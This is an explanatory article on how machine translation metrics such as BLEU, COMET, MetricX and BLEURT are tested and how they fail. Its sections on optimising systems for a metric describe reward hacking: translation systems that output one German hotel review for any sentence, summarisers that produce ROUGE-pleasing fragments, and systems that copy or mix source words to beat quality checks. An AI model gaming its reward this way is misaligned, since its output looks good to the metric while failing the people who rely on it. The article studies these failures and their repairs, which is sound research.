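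Knowles and colleagues tested metrics on a much cruder failure, translating Japanese news into Chinese with six versions of a system saved at different stages of its training. The earliest version produced almost pure nonsense, with a lot of repetition, but the metric UvA-MT rated it about as highly as the strong systems submitted to WMT. UvA-MT relies partly on the probability a language model assigns to each token of the translation, and language models tend to assign high probability to repetition, which may explain the result. CometKiwi and MetricX-25 also had some difficulty ranking the weakest versions. The test covered only one language pair, and the comparison with the WMT systems isn't exact because the metrics scored the nonsense as whole documents but the WMT systems in shorter segments.

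The same researchers tested metrics on candidate translations that contained text even though the source and reference were empty. BLEU gives such candidates a score of 0. Two neural metrics gave higher scores to longer candidates, and some whole passages scored near the middle of the range for real translations, although an invented passage is an obvious error. The test had only 40 cases, ten each of punctuation marks, words, phrases and longer passages.

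Work of this kind continued at WMT26 in October 2026. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists QEbreak, an audit of whether metrics treat omitted and added material differently, and a new benchmark for gender bias across occupations.

### Which errors do neural metrics catch?

Neural metrics catch many changes of meaning that BLEU misses. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning because the words are in a different order. BERTScore performed better on these pairs than the other metrics. Quinjica and colleagues cite an earlier test on ancient Chinese texts, in which neural metrics were also more reliable than BLEU when researchers introduced artificial errors.

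Quinjica and colleagues' benchmark contains 1,031 pairs in which one translation has a single error, and 334 in which it has a harmless change. Experts in classical Chinese chose the types of error after examining machine translations of 150 passages. In one pair, a duke became a king, and in another, crows became pigeons.

The table shows how much each edit lowered the score, again relative to the metric's average, so a positive number means a larger drop than average. The MetricX-24 figures are for a version that uses only the reference.

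| Edit | BLEU | COMET | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into modern Chinese instead of English | +0.88 | +2.08 | −1.52 |
| Pronoun changed, such as "he" to "I" | +0.06 | +0.04 | +1.15 |
| Object left out | −0.19 | +0.40 | +0.70 |
| Subject left out | −0.21 | +0.15 | +0.39 |
| Wrong word, such as "pigeon" for "crow" | −0.27 | −0.17 | +0.21 |
| Modern meaning given to an old word | −0.26 | −0.29 | +0.24 |
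| Tense changed | −0.29 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
| Title or rank changed | −0.12 | −0.50 | +0.01 |
| Harmless: space removed from a name | +0.50 | −0.53 | −0.18 |

Unlike BLEU, COMET and MetricX-24 responded clearly to missing subjects and objects. MetricX-24 was also the best at detecting changed pronouns and, in this version, the only metric to detect modern meanings given to old words. Quinjica and colleagues suggest that it benefited from artificial examples that its developers had added to its training data to make it better at spotting missing and added content.

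No metric reliably detected a wrong tense or rank, but a metric can respond to an error even if its score drops less than average. COMET's average drop is large partly because its score collapsed when the output was in Chinese, which makes its response to every other error look weak. A fairer comparison is with a harmless edit, such as a missing space. A wrong word lowered COMET's score noticeably more than a missing space did, so COMET did detect the error to some extent. Changing a duke into a king had about the same effect as the missing space.

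These are rather subtle errors in a language the metrics weren't trained on, and the results may be better for modern languages. The two experts who checked a sample of the edits gave the same verdict in only 67% of cases.

MetricX-24 failed badly in one case, hardly penalising translations into the wrong language. This is the easiest error in the table for a scholar who can't read classical Chinese to notice, and the easiest to fix with software. Knowles and colleagues mention a proposal to add automatic language identification to COMET, and the same check would work with MetricX.

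## What happens when a system is optimised for the metric?

Researchers usually test a metric on texts from systems that weren't built to raise its score. If a fault in the metric affects very few of those texts, it hardly changes the metric's agreement with human ratings. A system that searches for high scores will find texts affected by the fault much more often, because the fault gives them high scores.

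Suppose one in every 1,000 translations a system might produce is bad but gets a nearly perfect score. If the system produces one translation per sentence, the fault affects 0.1% of its output. If it produces 128 candidates for each sentence and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance that the candidates include at least one of these bad translations is 1 − 0.999^128, or about 12%. With 2,048 candidates, the chance is about 87%. Training on the score can do more damage, because it makes the system produce such translations more often.

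### Three ways to search for a high score

Reranking is the simplest method. The system generates several candidates, a program scores each one, and the highest-scoring candidate becomes the output. A new text has no human reference translation, so reranking normally relies on quality estimation, which compares a candidate only with the source.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding makes it possible to use a reference-based metric without a reference. Each candidate in turn stands in as the reference for the others, and the program keeps the candidate with the highest average score. If S is the set of candidates and u is the metric, the program chooses the candidate h that maximises:

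(1/|S|) × (sum of u(h, h′) for every h′ in S)

Suppose candidates A and B score 0.8 against each other, A and C score 0.7, and B and C score 0.5. A has the highest average score against the others, 0.75, so the program picks A. The idea is that a translation that resembles many other plausible ones is probably right.

The third method changes the system itself. A translation network normally learns by maximum likelihood, which means that training raises the probability it gives to each successive word of a human translation. As *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) points out, this doesn't teach the network which of two wrong translations is worse. Minimum risk training does. For a source sentence x with reference y, the program generates a set of candidates ŷ and calculates:

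risk = sum of P(ŷ | x) × Δ(ŷ, y) over the candidates

P is the probability the system gives a candidate, and Δ is the candidate's loss, for example 1 minus its metric score. If the system gives a probability of 0.7 to a candidate with a loss of 0.5, and 0.3 to one with a loss of 0.2, the risk is 0.41. Swapping the two probabilities lowers it to 0.29. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total risk over the training sentences, which shifts probability towards high-scoring translations.

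Reinforcement learning works on the same principle. The system produces a text, the score serves as a reward, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely.

### Training on BLEU and ROUGE

Google's researchers trained their 2016 translation system by maximum likelihood, then refined it with reinforcement learning. BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so they used GLEU instead, which counts matching sequences of one to four words and takes the lower of precision and recall. They then asked people fluent in both languages to rate English-to-French translations of 500 sentences on a scale of 0 to 6.

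| Translation | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Google's system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Google's system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | not applicable | 4.82 |

Reinforcement learning raised BLEU by 0.81 points but didn't improve the human rating. Any improvement may have been too small to detect in a sample of 500 sentences. Between the first two systems in the table, the human rating rose by about 0.18 for each extra BLEU point, so a gain of 0.81 points would predict a rise of only about 0.14. Still, the result made the researchers doubt that reinforcement learning was improving the translations, and they left it out of their experiments on Google's much larger production data.

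Training on ROUGE harmed the summaries. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained three versions of a system on CNN / Daily Mail. One was trained by maximum likelihood, one with ROUGE-L as its reward, and one with both. Five people then rated each version's summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Readability | Relevance |
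|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 38.30 | 14.81 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 15.75 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version trained only on ROUGE-L had the best ROUGE-1 score and by far the least readable summaries. One of them, about the racing driver Jenson Button, opened with two sentences taken almost word for word from the article, continued with fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has" and "In 11 races", and ended with the words "In" and "And". That summary's ROUGE-1 score was 50.0, compared with 41.6 for the maximum-likelihood summary and 44.0 for the combined version. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

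Combining the two methods solved the readability problem. Maximum likelihood rewards word sequences that people write, so it discourages the fragments that ROUGE-L does not penalise. The combined model had the best human ratings of the three and also scored higher on ROUGE than maximum likelihood alone. However, the model with the highest ROUGE-1 score had the worst human ratings.

### Does a learned reward hold up better?

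Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, replaced ROUGE with a metric learned from human choices. The OpenAI team collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained a network, called a reward model, to predict which summary people would prefer. They then trained a summariser using the reward model's score as the reward.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" compared ROUGE with its reward models by generating up to 2,048 summaries of a post and keeping the one each scored highest. People then judged whether they preferred the chosen summary to the human reference. As the number of candidates grew, the summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower quality, than those chosen by the reward models.

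The reward model had limits too. When Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers against an early version of it, light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward:

reward = r(x, y) − β × log(P_trained(y | x) / P_original(y | x))

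Here r is the reward model's score for summary y of post x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the trained system is ten times as likely as the original to produce a given summary, the penalty is about 2.3β. The penalty keeps the trained system's summaries close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

ROUGE also became less useful for evaluation, even though nobody had trained these summarisers on it. When two summaries came from systems trained by maximum likelihood, ROUGE matched people's judgement of which was better 57% of the time. For two summaries from the system trained on human preferences, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance. The reward models matched people's judgement on 62% of such pairs, but they tended to score long summaries too highly. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher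 in only 62.6% of cases, while human evaluators preferred it in 76.4%.

### One hotel review for every sentence

BLEURT is also learned from human ratings, and training on it produced a strange failure. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation systems on six metrics to see what kind of output each would encourage. The systems translated English to and from German, Chinese and Finnish. The researchers first trained each system by maximum likelihood, then applied minimum risk training with one metric, using 12 candidate translations per sentence, and kept the version that scored highest on that metric.

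Two of the metrics are new here. BARTScore is based on the probability that the language model BART would generate a text. UniTE, like COMET, is trained on human ratings and builds on XLM-RoBERTa. The table shows how the scores changed for English-to-German translation. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative.

| Metric used in training | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in BERTScore | Change in COMET |
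|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −177% | −574% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −107% | −435% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | −3% | +13% |
| UniTE, without the source | +19% | −32% | −12% | +3% |
| UniTE, with the source | +22% | −39% | −15% | −4% |

Training on BLEU itself changed nothing, because the researchers had already used BLEU to choose the best version from the first stage.

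When the system was optimised for BLEURT, its BLEU score fell to zero because it had largely stopped translating. It tended to produce a German hotel review whatever the source sentence was. The review praises the hotel's location and helpful staff, repeats this in slightly different words, and twice uses the non-existent word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful". The system produced exactly this text for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a nearly identical version for another 386, together more than a third of its output.

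Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation, because it scores highly against any reference. BLEURT scores mostly fall between 0 and 1, and the hotel review scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against the single letter "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you". BARTScore also had universal translations. A German-to-English system trained on it often produced just "Mallorca!" over and over.

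The researchers suggest two causes. The first is an imbalance in the training data. The German-English data contained many similar hotel reviews, with sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable", so the translation system could easily learn to produce them. BLEURT's training data also came from translation datasets and may have had the same bias. This explains why the system settled on hotel reviews, but only partly explains why BLEURT scored a hotel review so highly against "123". The researchers didn't test this explanation by retraining BLEURT on more balanced data.

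The second cause is the design of BARTScore, which rewards text that a language model gives a high probability. A repeated word gets a very high probability. In another version of the experiment, the researchers found endings that could be added to a correct translation without lowering its BARTScore.

In all three directions into English, COMET and UniTE scores rose along with BLEURT. The collapse happened in translation from English, most severely into German and Chinese. The English-to-German system trained on BLEURT also trained for much longer, because its BLEURT score kept rising for 5,750 steps, while the system trained on COMET reached its best score after 550.

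### How far did the repair work?

Yan and colleagues tried two repairs on the English-to-German system. The first, like the one Paulus and colleagues used for summaries, added maximum-likelihood training:

loss = λ × (minimum risk loss) + (1 − λ) × (maximum-likelihood loss)

With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore stayed about the same, while the metrics trained on human ratings rose. The maximum-likelihood part of the training objective compares every word with the human translation, so unrelated output such as a hotel review scores very badly.

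The second repair was to train the system on two metrics at once. Combining BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET stopped the collapse, and the combination with COMET raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%. The researchers also used entropy to measure how varied the output was. For 3,003 sentences, the highest possible entropy is 11.55 bits, when no two sentences are the same. Both combinations reached 11.55 bits, while the system trained on BLEURT alone had 6.58, the same as if it had produced only about 96 different sentences equally often.

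COMET and UniTE held up better than BLEURT and BARTScore when used alone, and neither led to a universal translation, but BLEU fell by 15% to 39%. Yan and colleagues suggest that the new translations may have used different words from the reference, but there were no human ratings to confirm this. COMET and UniTE often rose together, but this is weak evidence of improvement because both use the same language model and could share its faults. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't reveal a weakness common to all the metrics.

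### Rewards without references

Training on metrics is still common in translation research. *RIVAL* (2025) lists several recent examples, including a system that uses XCOMET, a newer version of COMET, to reward each token separately. Some systems now learn without human translations, using quality estimation as the reward. This allows training on languages with few translations, but it also removes the reference translation that might have exposed a nonsensical output.

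Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, found that systems trained this way could learn to repeat the source sentence in some language pairs, because the metric gave a copied sentence a perfect score. In one test, the researchers scored several outputs for an English sentence about gymnastics safety that was meant to be translated into Chinese. On a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (best), MetricX gave −2.36 to a Korean translation and −3.08 to an English paraphrase. A Chinese translation with an invented clause saying that athletes no longer had to worry about safety scored −2.05.

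Liu and colleagues therefore added two checks to MetricX. One pairs words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation, and lowers the reward if either text has many unmatched words. The other identifies the translation's language and gives the minimum reward of −25 if it is the wrong one. But a word copied from the source matches itself perfectly, so systems could raise their reward under the first check by mixing source words into the translation. The ordinary language detector did not reliably detect this, so the researchers added a second one designed for mixed-language text.

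With these checks in place, the system outperformed LLaMAX, a strong open multilingual model, across 1,414 language directions. The system was trained on MetricX, so evaluating it with MetricX and XCOMET could have favoured it, but the evaluation also included a BLEU variant, a model grader and human ratings.

### Wrong years and misspelt names

Choosing among finished translations is less likely to produce a hotel review, because every candidate comes from an ordinary system. The errors are smaller and easier to overlook. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) generated 100 candidates for each sentence and used MBR decoding to choose one. A German sentence reported that a musician called Green had left a band in 1970. With COMET as the metric, the chosen translation said 1980. In another sentence, the Algerian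 president Tebboune became "Tebboene". They found many such errors even though most candidates had the right number or name.

The table compares COMET with two overlap metrics, BLEU and chrF++, which counts matching sequences of characters as well as words. The middle column comes from a manual check of English-to-German and German-to-English translations. The last column shows how well people's names matched the reference in translations into German, where 100 is a perfect match.

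| Metric used to choose | Wrong numbers | Match of names |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% | 62.5 |
| chrF++ | 4.6% | 62.4 |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% | 54.2 |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% | 53.3 |

The usual search for the most probable translation scored 70.0 on names, higher than any of these. Part of that gap comes from the candidates, which the system sampled at random and were often of lower quality. But the system chose from the same candidates with all four metrics, so the difference between COMET and the overlap metrics comes from the metrics themselves.

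In an earlier test, COMET usually scored a correct translation above one with swapped numbers. Amrhein and Sennrich explain that this isn't enough because real candidates rarely differ in only one respect, so their ranking depends on how heavily the metric penalises each error. In German-to-English translation, changing a single letter of an ordinary noun lowered COMET's score by 0.27, while replacing an entire number lowered it by only 0.06. A candidate with the wrong year can therefore score higher than one with a misspelt noun. The imbalance remained when the researchers used human translations, rather than other candidates, as references.

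Retraining COMET with about 61,000 artificial examples of wrong numbers and names reduced such errors but did not eliminate them. The researchers suspect that COMET's underlying language model learns to represent different numbers very similarly, which later training can't easily undo.

### Can a different metric check the result?

If a system uses one metric to choose its translations, an obvious precaution is to evaluate them with another. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested whether this works in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro generate 128 candidate translations of each passage and used various metrics to choose among them. They compared the results with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. The table gives average scores over 14 language pairs. MetricX-QE is a version of MetricX that needs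 no reference translation, and lower MetricX scores are better.

| How the translation was chosen | MetricX | XCOMET | COMET-22 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 26.4 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 18.1 |
| MBR with XCOMET | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 18.5 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 23.2 |
| Reranking with MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 17.6 |

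Each metric gives its best score to the translations it was used to choose. XCOMET also scores the translations chosen by MetricX well above greedy decoding, but this agreement between metrics did not reliably match human judgments. When human raters marked the errors in translations of 400 passages in each of six language pairs, choosing by a single metric generally brought no improvement. In some cases, such as Chinese-to-English translation with MetricX, the results were significantly worse than greedy decoding.

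In one Chinese passage, a customer asks whether an order has been sent, and the seller replies that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET both selected a translation in which the seller says "they don't have it in stock yet". Both scored this fluent but seriously wrong sentence above the accurate greedy translation, while COMET-22 scored it lower. Kovacs and colleagues point out that MetricX compares candidates only with each other and ignores the source, so a mistake that occurs in many candidates can help a translation be selected.

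Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations chosen by MBR decoding. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mostly from better fluency, and that language models are now so fluent that little is left to gain. Any loss of accuracy then matters more. Their study used only one translation model and one rater per translation, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

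Combining metrics worked better. The researchers ranked the 128 candidates on each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. The best combination significantly beat greedy decoding in the human evaluation and came first in five of the six language pairs. A bad translation is less likely to be chosen if it has to score well on several metrics with different weaknesses.

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call the general problem "metric interference". They found that it also arises when developers use a metric to filter training data. Here too, the scores of individual translations were distorted even on metrics the developers hadn't used.

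In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), the organisers of the WMT translation contest warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that used reranking or MBR decoding. They combined trained metrics with scores from two model graders to reduce the bias, but some teams had used the same grading method, GEMBA, as a reward. The official ranking would therefore rely on human ratings.

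The automatic scores still helped decide which systems the raters would see. With 36 teams taking part, the organisers could have humans evaluate only about 18 systems per language pair. They took the eight highest-ranked systems that met limits on size and training data, then filled the remaining places from the top of the automatic ranking, which was the final ranking for the systems left out.

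## How well do metric scores agree with human judgement?

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same translations, a process called meta-evaluation. The result can also depend on the choice of systems, raters and formula for measuring agreement.

### Ranking systems and ranking translations

A system-level test checks whether a metric can tell which system is better overall. Each system gets two numbers, its average human rating and its metric score for the whole test set. Here are five imaginary systems:

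| System | Average human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 31 |
| B | 72 | 33 |
| C | 74 | 30 |
| D | 76 | 32 |
| E | 40 | 15 |

For years, WMT measured agreement with Pearson's correlation, r. Let h be the difference between a system's human rating and the average rating of all five systems, and let m be the same difference for the metric scores. Then:

r = (sum of h × m) / √((sum of h²) × (sum of m²))

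The correlation is 1 if the metric scores rise in a straight line with the ratings, 0 if there is no such relationship, and −1 if the scores fall as the ratings rise. In the example, the averages are 66.4 and 28.2, so system A has h = 3.6 and m = 2.8. Over all five systems:

r = 435.6 / √(891.2 × 222.8) ≈ 0.98

Pairwise accuracy, a simpler measure, is the share of system pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order. The five systems form ten pairs, and the metric orders seven correctly: the four that include E, plus A and B, A and D, and C and D. Its accuracy is therefore 70%, which looks mediocre when guessing would give 50%, although the same scores look almost perfect by the other measure.

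Lavie and colleagues credit this use of pairwise accuracy to a 2021 paper by Tom Kocmi and others, and WMT used it from 2021 to 2023. It suits developers, who usually have to decide whether one system is better than another. But it ignores the size of the difference, so ranking two nearly equal systems in the wrong order counts against a metric as much as reversing the best and the worst.

WMT therefore switched to soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which takes uncertainty into account. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, give the formula:

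SPA = average of (1 − |p_H − p_M|) over all pairs of systems

p_H is the p-value from a statistical test of whether the human ratings favour the first system, and p_M is the p-value from the same test on the metric scores. A value near 0 is strong evidence for the first system, a value near 1 for the second, and 0.5 favours neither. If p_H is 0.5 and p_M is 0.1, the metric scores favour the first system more strongly than the human ratings do, and the metric gets 0.6 for that pair. If p_H is 0.02 and p_M is 0.98, the metric scores strongly favour the wrong system, and the metric gets only 0.04. Gao and colleagues consider SPA a heuristic because a p-value doesn't measure how much better one system is.

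A segment-level test compares individual translations. If raters gave one translation of a paragraph 90 points and another 60, the metric should score the first one higher. WMT now compares only translations of the same source passage. Otherwise, a metric could do well merely by giving low scores to difficult passages, which most systems translate badly. Raters often give two translations the same score, while a metric's scores are rarely identical, so the test treats very small differences between metric scores as ties.

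### An edited translation that BLEU ranked sixth

The best-known disagreement between BLEU and human raters comes from NIST's 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation. Callison-Burch and colleagues compared the scores of seven entries and found that the one human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU.

The table gives the agreement between BLEU and the human ratings as R², the square of Pearson's correlation. R² is the share of the variation in one set of scores that can be explained by a straight-line relationship with the other.

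| Human rating | R² with all seven entries | R² without the top-rated entry |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Fluency | 0.002 | 0.742 |

English speakers produced the top-rated entry by choosing among machine translations of each Arabic phrase and then correcting the result. The accurate translation of the news item about Kharazi's boycott came from this entry. The other six entries came from statistical systems that built translations from phrases. All six systems were trained on the same collection of translated texts, and most were tuned to raise BLEU.

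With only seven entries, a single one can decide the result. Including an edited text in a test of a machine translation metric is less of a problem, because the editors improved the text and a measure of translation quality should have reflected the improvement.

Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore looked for the same problem in a fully automatic system. They chose Systran, which translated with hand-written rules, and compared it with two statistical systems on French-to-English translation. They trained one statistical system on 14 to 15 million words in each language and the other on only 1/64 of that data, so that the second system's BLEU score would be just above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system for fluency and adequacy. Systran had the lowest BLEU score, but the judges' ratings showed that this score vastly underestimated its quality.

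The test material probably contributed to this. The statistical systems were trained on proceedings of the European Parliament, and the test sentences came from the same collection, so these systems were more likely to reproduce the references' usual phrases. But BLEU was supposed to tolerate such differences in wording when averaged over a whole test set.

The problem also seems to have affected later evaluations. BLEU's correlation with human ratings for translation between English and German was low in most years from 2006 to 2012. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, suggest that this may have been because strong rule-based systems received low BLEU scores. By 2016, few rule-based systems remained in the WMT evaluations, and statistical systems mostly outperformed them.

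### How one bad system can make a metric look good

Outlier systems can also make the agreement look better than it is. In the example with five systems, E is far worse than the others, and the metric also scores it far lower. If we remove E, the correlation falls from 0.98 to exactly 0, and pairwise accuracy falls to 3/6, which is no better than chance.

Mathur and colleagues found real cases of this in the results of WMT's 2019 evaluation. They identified outliers from the human ratings alone, because removing a system that the metric had misjudged would hide the metric's mistake. For a rating s, they calculated:

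MAD = 1.483 × median of |s − median rating|

z = (s − median rating) / MAD

They treated a system as an outlier if its z was above 2.5 or below −2.5. The method uses medians because an extreme rating shifts an average much more than a median. In the example, the median is 72 and the MAD is about 3, so E's z is about −10.8 and the other four are well within the limits.

The table shows Pearson's correlation for three metrics, first with all systems and then without the outliers. YiSi-1 resembles BERTScore and compares the candidate with the reference, while YiSi-2 compares the candidate with the source.

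| Translation | Outliers | BLEU | YiSi-1 | YiSi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 2 of 22 | 0.97 → 0.81 | 0.99 → 0.92 | 0.92 → −0.01 |
| English to Kazakh | 2 of 11 | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.34 → 0.69 |
| English to Finnish | 1 of 12 | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.70 → 0.48 |
| Gujarati to English | 1 of 11 | 0.83 → 0.97 | 0.92 → 1.00 | −0.57 → 0.82 |

Without outlier systems, YiSi-2 went from apparently excellent to useless for English to German. BLEU's correlation with human judgement remained fairly good but fell further behind YiSi-1's, with the gap growing from 0.02 to 0.11. For Gujarati to English, removing the outlier raised the correlations, because it was a bad system that most metrics had scored too highly. Leaving it out hides that failure, so Mathur and colleagues warn against reporting only the figures without outliers.

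Correlations based on a few systems are unstable even without outliers. Earlier results had suggested that metrics stop working when all the systems are good, because the correlation for the top four was sometimes near zero or negative. Mathur and colleagues tried other groups of four and found that, for German to English, BLEU's ranking correlated perfectly with human ratings for the systems in second to fifth place, although the correlation was −1 for those in first to fourth. They concluded that 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to show whether metrics become less reliable as translations improve.

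### What does a gain of two BLEU points mean?

Mathur and colleagues also tested 1,362 pairs of systems for significant differences in human ratings and in metric scores. In half the pairs with no significant difference in BLEU, people still found one system better. In more than half the pairs with a significant BLEU difference of up to 3 points, people found no significant difference. Even with a gap of 3 to 5 points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality.

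Most papers at the time based their claims of progress on gains of 1 or 2 BLEU points. According to Mathur and colleagues, a gain of that size matched a real improvement only about half the time. YiSi-1, the character-based metric chrF and a trained metric called ESIM made fewer mistakes than BLEU. But more than half of each metric's mistakes were shared by all five metrics in the comparison, so agreement between metrics is weak evidence that they are right.

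Lavie and colleagues found a similar pattern in the WMT25 data. A lead of 0.87 BLEU points gave an 80% chance that the difference in BLEU was statistically significant, but a lead of 3.0 points was needed for an 80% chance that the raters' scores also differed significantly and favoured the same system. A statistically significant lead in BLEU is therefore not necessarily good evidence that a system's translations are better.

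Scoring more text reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a grader that consistently favours one system. Gao and colleagues used data from past WMT evaluations to estimate the difference between two systems' human ratings from the scores of GEMBA, a model grader. Their 95% confidence intervals should have contained the true difference 95% of the time, but they were very narrow and contained it only about 30% of the time.

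### How reliable are the human ratings?

All these comparisons treat the human ratings as correct. In 2019, WMT's annotators rated how well a translation conveyed the meaning of the source or reference on a slider from 0 to 100. In 2021, Markus Freitag and other researchers reported that experts who marked individual errors ranked systems differently from crowd raters. No metric could match both rankings perfectly, which cast doubt on earlier tests of metrics.

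The experts used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). An MQM annotator marks each error, gives it a category such as "mistranslation" or "omission", and decides whether it is major or minor, so another person can check the errors behind the score. The usual deduction is 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. A translation with one major mistranslation, two awkward phrases and a misplaced comma would lose 5 + 2 + 0.1 = 7.1 points.

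Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a simpler method that WMT later adopted for most languages. The annotator marks each error and its severity but not its category, then gives the whole translation a score from 0 to 100. The instructions describe 0 as "broken", 33 as "flawed", 66 as "good" and 100 as "perfect".

Marking the errors in a translation doesn't guarantee agreement on its overall score. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) studied MQM annotations of English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations from WMT's 2023 evaluation. Krippendorff's α is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the overall scores, it was well below 0.667, the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions.

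The table shows how well annotators agreed on specific errors. The figures are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1.

| What both annotators marked | Two people | A person and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping errors of any kind | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Major error | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Minor error | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Awkward wording | 0.19 | 0.13 |
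| Passage without errors | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Annotators often disagreed about whether a passage contained any errors, partly because long passages have many small imperfections to disagree about. Almaghout and colleagues point out that minor errors matter more as systems improve, because they increasingly determine which of the best systems ranks first.

Such disagreement among annotators especially limits segment-level tests, because a metric can't closely match every annotator if they don't match each other. At system level, random disagreements tend to cancel out over hundreds of passages. But if most annotators overlook the same kind of error, averaging won't correct for it, and a metric that correctly detects the error will agree less with the human scores.

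### Metrics that lack the necessary information

A metric can also agree with human ratings for the wrong reasons. To check for this, WMT includes sentinel metrics, which are trained on human ratings but without information they would need to judge a translation properly. If a sentinel does well, the test is too easy or rewards a shortcut.

Sentinel-src takes only the source text as input and gives every translation of a passage the same score, so it can't distinguish better translations or systems from worse ones. Sentinel-cand takes only the candidate translation. It can detect awkward or broken sentences, but not whether a fluent sentence is about the right subject.

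At WMT25, sentinel-src had a system-level SPA of 0.51, about what one would expect from a metric that can't distinguish between systems. Its segment-level accuracy was 0.19, because it gives every translation of a passage the same score and so could be right only when the raters had also scored two translations equally. If WMT had compared translations of different passages, sentinel-src could have done better by predicting which passages were hard to translate.

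Sentinel-cand, which scores the candidate translation without the source, reached 0.57 at system level and 0.49 at segment level. Lavie and colleagues note that the sentinels ranked low, as intended. Yet sentinel-cand outscored CometKiwi at both levels, even though CometKiwi compares the candidate with the source. Sentinel-cand also narrowly beat GPT-4.1 at segment level. Bad translations are often disfluent as well as inaccurate, so a metric can agree considerably with raters without checking the meaning.

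### Which metrics did best at WMT25?

The WMT25 evaluation, published in November 2025, compared 48 metrics and model graders on translations from around 20 systems for each of 16 language pairs. The organisers chose difficult source texts and used passages of several sentences. They also prompted 12 general language models to score the translations, without giving them references or examples.

The table shows averages over the 14 language pairs with reference translations. The system-level figures are SPA scores, and the segment-level figures are the share of translation pairs that the metric ordered correctly, with ties allowed. TASER is a grader that uses OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

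| Metric | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER without reference | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.484 |

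Large language models agreed best with human judgement at system level. At segment level, the top three metrics were YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, which all measure similarity to the reference and were not trained on human ratings. Even BLEU beat COMET-22 at both levels. This reversed the results of recent years, and Lavie and colleagues called for more research to explain it.

The researchers ruled out one explanation by recalculating the system-level results with ordinary pairwise accuracy, and the results hardly changed. Another analysis explained part of the reversal. Some of the translation systems had been built to score well on metrics such as COMET. When the researchers kept only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU stayed at 0.77. Sentinel-cand rose even more, from 0.572 to 0.684. It uses the same underlying language model as COMET-22,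 so both metrics may have given the tuned systems' translations high scores.

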